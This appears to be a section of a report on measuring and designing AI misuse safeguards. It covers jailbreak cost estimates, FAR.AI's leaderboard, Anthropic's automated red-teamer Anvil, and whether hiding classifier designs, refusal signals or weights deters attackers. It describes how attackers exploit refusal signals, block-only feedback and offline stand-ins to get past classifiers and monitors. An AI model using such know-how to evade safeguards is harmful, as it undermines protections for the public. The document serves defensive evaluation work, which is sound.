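*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposes a stricter check. The evaluator alters the defended classifier slightly so that failures are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on the altered version. If the attack doesn't find these planted failures, it was too weak to support any conclusion about the original. Switching the defence off can miss this weakness, because it also removes whatever was obstructing the attack. Planting failures leaves the obstruction in place, so the check can detect an attack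 that succeeds against the bare model but can't find failures in the defended one.

A developer could do the same with a text monitor. It might secretly give a testing copy 20 weaknesses and ask the red team to attack that copy along with the real one. If the team finds 14, the developer has a rough estimate, 70 per cent, of how often the team finds a weakness that is there. (Rough because planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.)

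Kaur's formula requires the test's chance of success against an unsafe system, which testers rarely know. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues lets us estimate it for one automated search. People had shown that all 29 scenarios could be broken, and the search broke about 20 of them, so that chance was about 0.69. Even if the search never succeeded against a safe system, a single failed run would divide the odds that a system is unsafe by only about three. Further runs would help less than the formula suggests if they missed the same weaknesses as the first.

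### Which part of the system refused

A strong attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguard being tested. When a filter screens a model's incoming requests, either the filter or the model can refuse, and most published results combine the two kinds of refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted them separately. When the filter blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the model. An evaluator can therefore search saved responses for that message to separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals.

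The researchers put one text filter in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 requests in each condition. When the requests were in a part of the input that the filter doesn't check, it blocked none of them, so every refusal came from the model. When the filter checked disguised requests as the attacker had sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter accounted for 41 to 45 per cent of the requests stopped. When they gave the filter the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 and accounted for 99 per cent of the requests stopped.

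When an attacker disguises a request, a deployed filter receives only the disguised version, but an evaluator can easily give the filter the original by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference code for one defence keeps a single version of each request and uses it at every stage, and they found the same problem in four other released test programs. The largest benefit they had measured for that defence was a drop of 63 percentage points in attack success. When the defence could read only what the attacker had sent, the drop shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

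The filter's share of the blocked requests doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because a filter that acts first is credited with blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. A system whose filter contributes nothing may still be safe because of the model. To find out what the filter adds, the tester has to run the attack with the filter switched off too, preferably on a model that doesn't refuse much by itself. On Pixtral 12B, which was such a model, the attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time without a filter, 59 and 61 per cent with two filters that couldn't read the relevant part of the input, and 2 per cent with one that could. A developer who had tested the first two filters on a model that refused the attack by itself might have credited them with its refusals, and found out that they didn't help only after changing the model.

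### Hours, queries and dollars

Developers often describe a safeguard's strength by the effort it has withstood. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty in which outsiders tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and MediaPost reported that the company said the system had withstood more than 3,000 hours of these attacks. Hours are easy to understand, but the total counts an expert's hour the same as a beginner's and leaves out what the participants could see and what tools they had.

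Counting queries works better for automated attackers, and a service can count them exactly. But an attacker learns more from a query that returns a score than from one that returns a refusal. Effort measured in dollars can be compared with what a criminal might be able to afford. But the dollar figure depends on what the developer charges for its model, so a price cut makes the same safeguard look weaker.

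All three units are hardest to interpret when the attacker never succeeds. Suppose somebody makes 3,000 independent attempts at $2 each and they all fail. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard, at $2 each, and all of them fail. If each attempt's probability of success, $p$, were above 0.001, that many failures in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so 0.001 is the upper limit on $p$ with 95 per cent confidence. An attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one success, and should therefore expect to need about 1,000 or more, at a cost of roughly $2,000 or more. In general, after $n$ failures the upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the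 rule of three. The lower bound on the attacker's expected cost is therefore about a third of what the tester spent, so a developer needs a large test to support a claim that an attack would be expensive.

The expected cost is also an average, so some attackers will succeed for less. If $p$ is exactly 0.001, an attacker willing to spend $200 has about a 10 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten such attackers succeeds is 63 per cent.

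Above all, the bound applies only to an attacker who draws attempts from the same pool in the same way, not to one who learns from failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it quickly.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

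FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, has estimated such costs for commercial models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It broke widely available jailbreaks down into 67 techniques and tested combinations of them on four models in June and July 2026. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers used language models to generate 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

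Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. They ran the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and called a combination universal in that domain if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them.

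| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between the first two models and the other two is large and almost certainly real, but the dollar figures aren't all the same kind of estimate. The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent on the model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $14,000 is a 95 per cent lower bound from the rule of three. Timm and colleagues give the same bound for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reflects the size of their search and doesn't measure how strong Claude's or GPT's safeguards are.

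They also calculated what a careful attacker would pay to find and confirm one universal jailbreak. Excluding biology, the cost ranged across domains from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions they tried.

The figures also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Among the random combinations, 6 per cent were universal on Grok 4.5 and 2 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77 and 46 per cent of the expert's. The study left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them at this scale would have been too expensive, though Timm and colleagues note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adaptive attacks overturned earlier claims of robustness, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weak evidence of how those models would hold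 up against a determined expert.

The 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak was stricter than it looks, because the automated judge that decided which answers were harmful enough to count missed many real successes. When the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, they found that it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to register at 75 per cent. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would register at about 67 per cent on average, below the threshold. That may be part of the reason why biology produced no universal jailbreaks on any of the four models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations included ten such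 jailbreaks on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but argue that the ranking would not change.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets it to help with attacks in the five domains. FAR.AI chose this threshold because other developers already run defences that can meet it, such as monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations. According to FAR.AI, failing the standard proves that a model's safeguards fall short of the state of the art, but passing doesn't guarantee security. Treating the two results differently seems right, because a run of failed attacks can prove little.

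*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) adds that the prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, and that FAR.AI will update the leaderboard as new models appear. A newer model won't necessarily rank higher. For example, Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall.

### Automated and human red teams

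In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers from April to September. In November, it published results for Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that runs many Claude sessions in parallel and adjusts its attacks to the target's replies. The figures below come from a Chinese news report by 智东西, *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

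In one bounty on a biological classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight test questions. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then ran Anvil on the same questions against three generations of the classifier, giving 24 comparisons. In 23 of them, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the people had, and in the other it tied. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information.

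The two sets of hours aren't comparable, because Anvil's sessions ran in parallel and the 430 hours were individual people's working time. Requests are a fairer unit, and Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests. In a separate test of whether a model could be made to reveal its hidden reasoning, Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. Each number comes from a single first success, so luck may explain some of the gap. But by the time Anvil had made as many requests as the experts needed for one leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks.

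Anvil may also have had better information, because it has tools for probing classifier scores, which attackers don't normally see. It completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while an earlier Anthropic system completed 75 on a similar budget. The earlier system lacked both those tools and the means to explore complex strategies.

A third comparison shows how much the result depends on the definition of success. Outside experts attacked 22 combinations of a cybersecurity task and a guarded model, and reported breaking 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations in the full set, each within three and a half hours, under the rule that the guarded model must do everything itself. That rule makes sense for measuring the safeguard, but a criminal wouldn't follow it, so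 the nine rejected cases still matter for estimating the risk of an attack.

Anthropic also used Anvil to track the classifier against reasoning leaks across successive updates, and the measured improvement depended heavily on the test. On a fixed set of recorded attacks, the share it missed fell nearly eightyfold, from 31.5 to 0.4 per cent. Against Anvil, which could adapt, the number of requests needed for half of the sessions to succeed rose only about threefold, from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. In real traffic, successful extraction fell from 18.6 to 8.1 per cent on Opus 5 and from 33.8 per cent to zero on Fable 5.1, though Anthropic made other improvements in the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole drop.

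These results weaken any claim that gives a safeguard's strength in human hours. The classifier was hard to beat for the people in the biological bounty, who found one serious jailbreak in 430 hours of work, but not for an attacker with a tool like Anvil. Outsiders can't easily build such a tool on Claude, because Claude's safeguards, when switched on, blocked up to 97 per cent of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. They would need another capable model with weaker protection. Anvil also succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so a figure in human hours becomes less informative as the models available to attackers improve.

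Human testers still found kinds of attack that Anvil missed. When Anthropic sorted a sample of the biological attacks into 54 kinds, people and Anvil had both found 30, only Anvil had found 6, and only people had found 18. The kinds that only people found tended to be weaker, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's own. But a developer who replaced its bounties with Anvil would miss a third of the kinds of attack in that sample.

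## Does hiding how a safeguard works protect it?

Anything that helps a red team understand a safeguard could also help a criminal, so developers have a reason to keep their safeguards' designs secret. Security specialists call this security through obscurity, and most disapprove of it. Their reasons come from long experience with ciphers and software, and some of those reasons apply to AI safeguards better than others.

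### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that it would cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Armies lose equipment, so an enemy will probably learn how the system works eventually. The secret should therefore be the key, because an army can change a key much faster than it can design and distribute a new system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same point: "The enemy knows the system being used." According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Kerckhoffs' requirement remains one of the main rules for designing modern ciphers.

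The principle concerns what designers should assume and doesn't require them to publish anything. A designer could build a system that withstands a fully informed enemy and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can help, because attackers would first have to find out how the system works, but they object to relying on it.

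Security researchers have since added two arguments for openness itself. The first is that outsiders find flaws that the designers missed. Programmers call this Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's qualification that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly. The second argument is that secrecy lets owners neglect flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes Schneier on the time before researchers routinely published software bugs, when companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them.

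Cryptographers now expect a new cipher to go through open review before anybody relies on it. NIST chooses cryptographic standards through multi-round competitions in which every candidate must publish its full design. SIKE, a key-exchange method meant to withstand quantum computers, was a leading candidate. In 2022 researchers broke SIDH, the older method SIKE was based on, and their attack worked on SIKE too. NIST had not yet adopted SIKE as a standard, so the discovery did little damage.

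The makers of the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for rail travel and building access, kept its cipher secret. Researchers worked it out anyway, and in 2009 Courtois published a paper on cloning the cards. By then passengers were carrying the cards and building owners had installed readers, so the flaw was much more expensive to fix than it would have been before release.

These examples show how openness can help, but not how often it does. Researchers have little to publish about a secret design that nobody has broken. Park and Park know of no rigorous study that compares open and secret designs in practice, perhaps because it is hard to tell what would have happened to a secret design if its owner had made it public.

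### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hall and colleagues apply this experience to AI in general, and much of their advice also fits safeguards. They want developers to publish threat models that include what a system does not protect against, so that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the system is meant to stop it. They think AI researchers have put more effort into describing what their systems guarantee than what they don't. They also recommend inviting outside scrutiny and agreeing on procedures for reporting flaws, usually by warning the developer privately before publishing. Most people can't judge an AI system for themselves, and many can't avoid being subject to one, so Hall and colleagues think the public needs other reasons to trust these systems, such as the certification and testing that engineers and drug companies rely on.

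Hall and colleagues also see a difficulty that they believe is new, and they know of no good parallel for it in security. Developers train many AI systems to score well on a numerical measure that only approximates the system's purpose. Once people know the measure, they can aim for a high score and ignore that purpose, so publishing the full details can make the system less useful.

An attacker who knows what raises a harm classifier's score can avoid it, but may not need to know the classifier's exact settings. Spam filters seem to be a fairly close parallel. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes early attacks that got spam past a filter by adding words common in legitimate email. The attackers needed only some idea of which words were good or bad, so keeping the filter's exact settings secret would not have stopped them.

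### A model of who looks where

Park and Park's paper, published in October 2026, uses game theory to examine the argument about outside scrutiny. The players are hackers looking for flaws, either researchers, who report what they find so that the owner can fix it, or attackers, who exploit the flaw or sell it. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, which is free if the system is open but has a cost if it is closed. Openness includes documentation, paying researchers for their reports, and promising not to sue them.

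The first hacker to find a flaw in a system wins it. If several hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ wins with probability

$$p_i=\frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)},$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill, $w$ is a function that gives more weight to greater skill, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. A hacker with twice the weight of a single rival wins two times in three. The reward for winning depends on the value of the system and on the hacker's own motivation. Attackers tend to have higher motivation, because a serious flaw can be worth far more to a criminal than a researcher would earn by reporting it. Park and Park count a system as more secure than another if a researcher is more likely to win it and an attacker is less likely to.

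They then look for equilibria, where no hacker would gain by changing plans alone. Their main theorem has two parts. The first applies to every equilibrium in which somebody might examine a closed system. If a fifth of all hackers are attackers, then attackers win more than a fifth of the total value hackers win from closed systems and less than a fifth of the total from open ones. The second part, which holds only if there are enough hackers, is that for any open system and any closed one, an attacker is more likely to win the closed one and a researcher is more likely to win the open one.

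This happens because the effort of examining a closed system deters researchers more than attackers. At any given level of skill, only hackers who value a flaw highly will make that effort, and a disproportionate number of them are attackers. Also, as more hackers examine the open systems, each is less likely to succeed there, so examining a closed system becomes worth the effort for the most motivated.

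To isolate the effect of motivation, Park and Park assume that researchers and attackers are equally skilled on average. They also assume that very high motivation is more common among attackers, and that some hackers will always value a flaw enough to look for it even in a closed system. The paper leaves out what happens after a discovery, so it assumes that a researcher's report makes the system safer.

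Park and Park calculated upper limits on the number of hackers needed for 54 combinations of cost, motivation and differences in skill, with a fifth of the hackers malicious. The limit was below 100 in 48 of the combinations, and as low as 6 in one. But it rose to 4,303 where the closed system was expensive to examine, skill made a big difference, and researchers were nearly as motivated as attackers. The true numbers are probably lower, since the calculation was cautious. For a widely used chatbot, even a few hundred interested hackers seems realistic. Nasr and colleagues' competition drew more than 500 participants.

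The proof also assumes that at least some researchers can examine open systems for free. That group can be tiny, and could consist of people who find flaws by accident. But if everybody has to pay even a small amount, the result may fail when the number of hackers is very large. Open systems would then be so crowded that only the most motivated hackers bothered with any system, and the mix of researchers and attackers would become the same everywhere. Park and Park still expect open systems to be safer with realistic numbers of hackers, but they haven't proved it.

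This caveat matters for language models. Ordinary users stumble on simple failures for free, but finding a universal jailbreak on a well-protected model takes time and money.

### When secrecy works

A much smaller example shows when secrecy protects a system. It isn't taken from Park and Park, and its numbers are only illustrative. One researcher and one attacker, equally skilled, each choose between an open system and a closed one. The researcher values a find at 1 and the attacker at 3. Examining the closed system reduces the payoff by 1. If both choose the same system, each has an even chance of getting the find.

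The researcher does better by choosing the open system, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can therefore share the open system, for an expected reward of $3/2=1.5$, or attack the closed one alone, for $3-1=2$, and so chooses the closed one. The researcher wins the open system, and the attacker is certain to win the closed one because secrecy has kept away the researcher, the only person who would have reported its flaw.

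If the cost rises to 2, the attacker gains only $3-2=1$ from being the only player to examine the closed system. Both players now choose the open system, leaving the closed one unexamined. Secrecy has worked in this case, since the closed system is safe while the attacker has an even chance of breaking the open one. With two equally skilled players, the attacker avoids the closed system whenever examining it costs more than half of what a find is worth. Park and Park's two-player result has the same exception.

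More players can remove this protection. Suppose there are seven researchers and three attackers, and the cost is still 2. If all ten examined the open system, each attacker could expect only $3/10=0.3$, so one of them would do better to examine the closed system alone and gain $3-2=1$. A second attacker wouldn't join, because half of the reward is 1.5, which is less than the cost. An attacker is now certain to break the closed system, while the probability that an attacker breaks the open one is $2/9$.

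| Hackers | Cost of examining the closed system | Chance that an attacker wins the open system | Chance that an attacker wins the closed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher, 1 attacker | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 researcher, 1 attacker | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 7 researchers, 3 attackers | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 7 researchers, 3 attackers | 4 | 30% | 0% |

The theorem needs many hackers because a few may not crowd the open system enough to drive anybody to the closed one. In the last row, crowding makes no difference because examining the closed system costs more than a flaw is worth to any attacker. Park and Park rule this case out by assuming that somebody will always value a flaw enough to examine the closed system.

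Secrecy can protect a system when getting round it costs more than any attacker would pay, or when someone else's system is easier to attack and not too crowded with other attackers. A criminal who wants harmful instructions may not care which model supplies them, and FAR.AI found that universal jailbreaks for some models are cheap. If hiding a safeguard only sends such a criminal to another company's model, it protects the developer's reputation but does little for the public.

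### Do language-model safeguards fit the model?

Hiding how a safeguard works probably doesn't make a language model much harder to attack, because anyone with an account can send requests and learn from the replies. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the MELON defence, full knowledge of its design added 19 percentage points to the success rate of a search that already succeeded most of the time without it. Keeping the design secret is therefore useful, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who could run the search.

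Researchers also face restrictions that attackers can ignore. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to leave out parts of their findings. In Park and Park's model, a closed system hinders everyone equally, so accounting for these restrictions makes secrecy look worse than it does in the model.

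A developer can also reduce the work for researchers alone by showing the design only to testers it trusts. Park and Park compare systems open to everyone with systems closed to everyone, so their theorem gives no reason to think that publishing a safeguard's design is better than sharing it privately with a large and capable group of testers.

The assumption that a report leads to a repair fits AI least well. When a researcher reports a bug in ordinary software, the owner can often fix it permanently. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI security may be more like biosecurity than cybersecurity, because vulnerabilities in both AI and biology are hard to fix. If so, publishing a weakness could help attackers long before anyone could fix it.

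Developers can clearly block the particular attacks that people report against deployed safeguards, but they may not fix the underlying weakness. Anthropic's updates to its classifier against reasoning leaks worked far better against recorded attacks than against Anvil, which could adapt, so much of that weakness seems to have remained. Similarly, OpenAI's British testers could still find a universal jailbreak after repeated rounds of repairs.

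Openness helps less when some flaws can't be fixed. In the example with ten hackers, a researcher gets to the open system first with probability $7/9$. If only half of the reported flaws can be fixed, and attackers eventually find the rest, the chance that an attacker breaks the open system rises from 22 to 61 per cent. If none can be fixed, the chance is 100 per cent, the same as for the closed system.

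Park and Park consider systems with many flaws and expect the results to hold, because hackers would play the game again after each discovery. This argument is convincing if the flaws eventually run out or become much harder to find. But a language model accepts any text of any length, and nobody has shown that its jailbreaks run out.

They also discuss the AI tools that now help people find software flaws faster than developers can fix them. The delay in repairs might discourage researchers from reporting flaws, and the tools might make flaws more profitable for attackers. Park and Park point out that either change would strengthen their conclusion that attackers are more likely to win in closed systems. That is true within the model, but the model omits that slow repairs also make it less useful for a researcher to find a flaw first.

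Even so, publicity can help when no repair is possible. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymised data. Organisations such as AOL and Netflix released records about their users, believing that nobody could identify the people in them, but researchers did. No anonymisation technique has since proved perfect, but organisations now seem less willing to publish such data. Similarly, a developer that learns it can't repair a safeguard could restrict who may use the model or remove the dangerous ability, but only if somebody finds the weakness and reports it.

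### The case for assuming a less informed attacker

Miller and colleagues argue that not every defence has to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it. They studied image classifiers guarded by a separate detector that looks for signs of tampering. They accept that an attacker may well learn about the classifier by querying it or training a similar one. The detector is harder to learn about, because designs vary widely and an attacker may have no way to query it.

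Miller and colleagues propose testing against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. They think full knowledge of the detector would probably have to come from an insider, and that organisations have other defences against insiders, such as limiting what each employee knows. A system could also choose at random among several detectors, so that even an insider couldn't predict which one would check a given image.

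In their results, hiding the detector roughly halved the attacker's success, though the detector stopped most attacks even without secrecy. A larger change to an image is more likely to fool the classifier but also more likely to trigger the detector, so an attacker does best with a change of intermediate size. With the best size, about 13 per cent of attacks got past both the classifier and the detector when the attacker didn't know the detector, and about 25 per cent did when the attacker knew it completely.

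Pavlovic (2011) raises a more general objection to Kerckhoffs's principle in *Gaming security by obscurity*. Modern cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power but unlimited ingenuity, so that somebody will find any feasible attack. Real attackers are less clever, so a defender might gain something from using a design that is hard to work out and from studying the attackers' methods. This argument was reasonable in 2011, but it is weaker now that AI agents can design attacks, as one did against OpenAI's open-weight monitor.

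Miller and colleagues acknowledge an exception to their argument in a footnote. If the system reveals that it has rejected an input, an attacker can query the detector after all. A chatbot that refuses a request on the spot reveals the rejection, so their argument applies better to a monitor that silently flags conversations for later review.

Carlini and colleagues considered it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers can only query the system. They would let a defender rely only on secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, as cryptographers do with keys. They also say that a defence which withstands a fully informed attacker will withstand a less informed one, but that the reverse isn't true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that testing with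 full access allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

Miller and colleagues suspect that no detector could withstand a fully informed attacker while keeping false alarms acceptably low. If they are right, it would be a mistake to reject every defence that fails a test against such an attacker. A developer should still run the test, without treating it as pass or fail, because the paper's 13 per cent figure applies only while the detector's design stays secret. After a leak, the developer would face the 25 per cent rate.

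## Which details to withhold, and from whom

A developer that keeps a safeguard secret may be hiding several things: the design (which monitors the safeguard uses and how they fit together), the monitors' trained weights, a key or random seed used while the system runs, the signals users get back, and any attacks the developer knows will work. Attackers, testers and the public each lose something different when a developer hides these, and some are much easier than others to replace after a leak.

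| What the developer hides | What attackers lose | What testers lose | What the public loses | Replacement after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Some time | A lot, unless the developer briefs them | Grounds for trusting the safeguard | Slow, and the new design needs new tests |
| Monitor's weights | Unlimited practice in private | Their strongest tests, unless they get a copy | Some independent research | Retraining, which stops many old attacks but not all |
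| Key or random seed | The ability to predict a particular run | Almost nothing | Nothing | Usually quick |
| Signals to users | Guidance for the next attempt | A lot, unless they have their own interface | Explanations of mistaken refusals | The developer can cut off the signal, but attackers keep what they learned |
| Working attacks | A ready-made method | Examples for checking repairs | A warning, unless someone publishes the finding | None, so the developer has to repair the weakness |

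A developer can also publish part of a design. Anthropic has listed in detail what the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should and shouldn't block, without explaining how the classifiers decide. An outsider can use the list to recognise a failure even if they don't know what caused it.

### Secrets that work like keys

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key because the defender can recover from a leak by changing it. A replaceable secret also makes testing easier, because testers can know everything except the current key, and their results should still apply when the developer changes it. If the design itself is the secret, a developer who replaces it after a leak will have a new safeguard that nobody has tested.

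Carlini and colleagues say a defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for every input, provided it still works when attackers know how it draws them. They consider fixed random numbers added to a classifier's outputs a bad secret. If an attacker expects an output of 0.90 and gets 0.93, the hidden number is 0.03, and the attacker can subtract it from then on.

Some designers of image classifiers have tried to build in real keys. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a classifier that uses a secret key to transform each picture before classifying it. The algorithm is public, and the designers say that nobody can extract the key from the model. But changing the key means retraining the model, which takes far longer than changing a cipher's key.

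*Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a neural network with a secret key built into it. Its designers accept that an attacker who can use one of these systems can construct a working attack from its inputs and outputs, without learning the key. The attack then fails on systems with other keys, so the key stops an attack from spreading but doesn't protect the system under attack. This could help a manufacturer that sells many separate devices, although the designers think individual keys would be impractical for cheap mass-market ones. It helps a chatbot much less, because all of its users share one service and an attacker needs to beat only that one.

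These keys are weaker than a cipher's because an attacker can get past a monitor without finding them. Any input that the monitor misjudges is enough, whereas reading an encrypted message requires finding the key, and a 128-bit key has about $3\times10^{38}$ possible values. This weakness is probably why Nasr and colleagues could defeat Data Sentinel and MELON, which both rely on a hidden check.

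Random choices are more useful when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose a service checks each request with one of ten monitors, picked at random, and an attack gets past three of the ten. The attack has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on one attempt and an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five. If the service bans the account at the first block, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once with that account stays at 30 per cent.

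### What a refusal reveals

A system is easier to attack when the attacker can tell whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a layered system of their own. They succeeded on 71 per cent of harmful requests when they could see which layer had refused, and on 33 per cent when they prepared the attack on a stand-in system.

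Hiding the signal may not account for all of that difference, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. In the stand-in case, the researchers chose their best candidates by trying them on separate parts of the target, which a real attacker might not be able to do. The filters had an advantage too. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) notes that the researchers let them block 15 per cent of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

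McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal even when a filter made the decision. Response times can also reveal that a filter blocked a request, because a request stopped by the first filter gets a faster answer, so they suggest sending every request through all the stages. The developer then pays to generate some answers that nobody will see, but this costs little if the filters block few requests. They also advise developers not to release a filter or a close relative of it, either as an open-weight model or as a separate moderation service, because attackers could practise on it.

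In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 told users which component had blocked a request, and that an attacker could work this out for GPT-5 over several queries. Anthropic still gives users this information. Its *Refusals and fallback* says that a classifier's refusal comes with the name of the relevant policy area, and its billing guide explains that this label distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model.

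This openness helps ordinary customers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A programmer who knows a classifier has stopped a debugging request can send it to another model. Without an explanation, the programmer may waste time looking for a fault in the code. A developer could go further and hide the block by giving a misleading answer, but this would also mislead every customer blocked by mistake.

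A red team can test whether a filter's refusals look the same as the model's. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 refusals, half from each, and asks testers to guess the source of each one from its wording and timing. Random guesses would be right about 50 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. If the testers are right 70 per cent of the time, the refusals still reveal their source. Testers should do this test before the developer tells them which component produced each refusal. They should then use that information to attack the components.

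### An attack that needed only block decisions

Hiding everything except the decision to block may still not be enough. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute, using only block decisions as feedback, succeeded against Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological-misuse classifiers. The attack cost $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier, and cost $210 and took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's.

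Both developers confirmed the result, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* includes their qualifications. The testing accounts were exempt from bans, but the repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned. The attack also took months to develop, whereas Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Both companies have introduced measures against this attack since the tests in November 2025.

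The exemption matters a great deal. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries had raised a flag, and the service had banned every account at its 100th flag. The attacker would have used up 3,300 accounts, which would have added $3,300 to the cost of the attack at $1 per account, or $165,000 at $50 per account.

Publishing this rule would hardly weaken it. An attacker who knew the limit could abandon each account after 99 flags, but would then need 3,334 accounts. The rule's protection comes from the price of an account and the number of queries the attack needs, and the developer doesn't have to hide either. Hiding the classifiers' scores, weights and designs did not stop the institute's attack. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend adding monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

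A developer can also charge for failed attempts. The institute's queries to Anthropic's classifiers cost an average of a twentieth of a cent each. At one cent each, they would have cost $6,600. Anthropic now charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model answers, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to refusals in biology, frontier model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic chose these areas because its classifiers wrongly flag the fewest requests there.

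*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an early proposal for monitoring an account's queries over time, acknowledges that such monitoring can't detect an attack built entirely offline. McKenzie and colleagues prepared their attack on a stand-in for the target, and then needed only about 40 queries to the target itself for each harmful request, few enough to attract little attention. Keeping a monitor's weights private didn't stop the institute's attack, but it is still useful because it pushes attackers towards methods that require many visible queries.

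### Testing the monitoring itself

The simplest test of monitoring across requests is to replay an old attack. A developer could feed the monitor the full query log from a red-team exercise, in order, and count the queries before it raises an alarm. But the people who produced that log weren't trying to avoid this monitor. A stronger test gives red-teamers the monitor's rules, ordinary accounts that can be banned, and money to obtain more accounts. The amount they spend gives an estimate of what evasion costs, as in the separate test of identity checks that Clymer and colleagues proposed.

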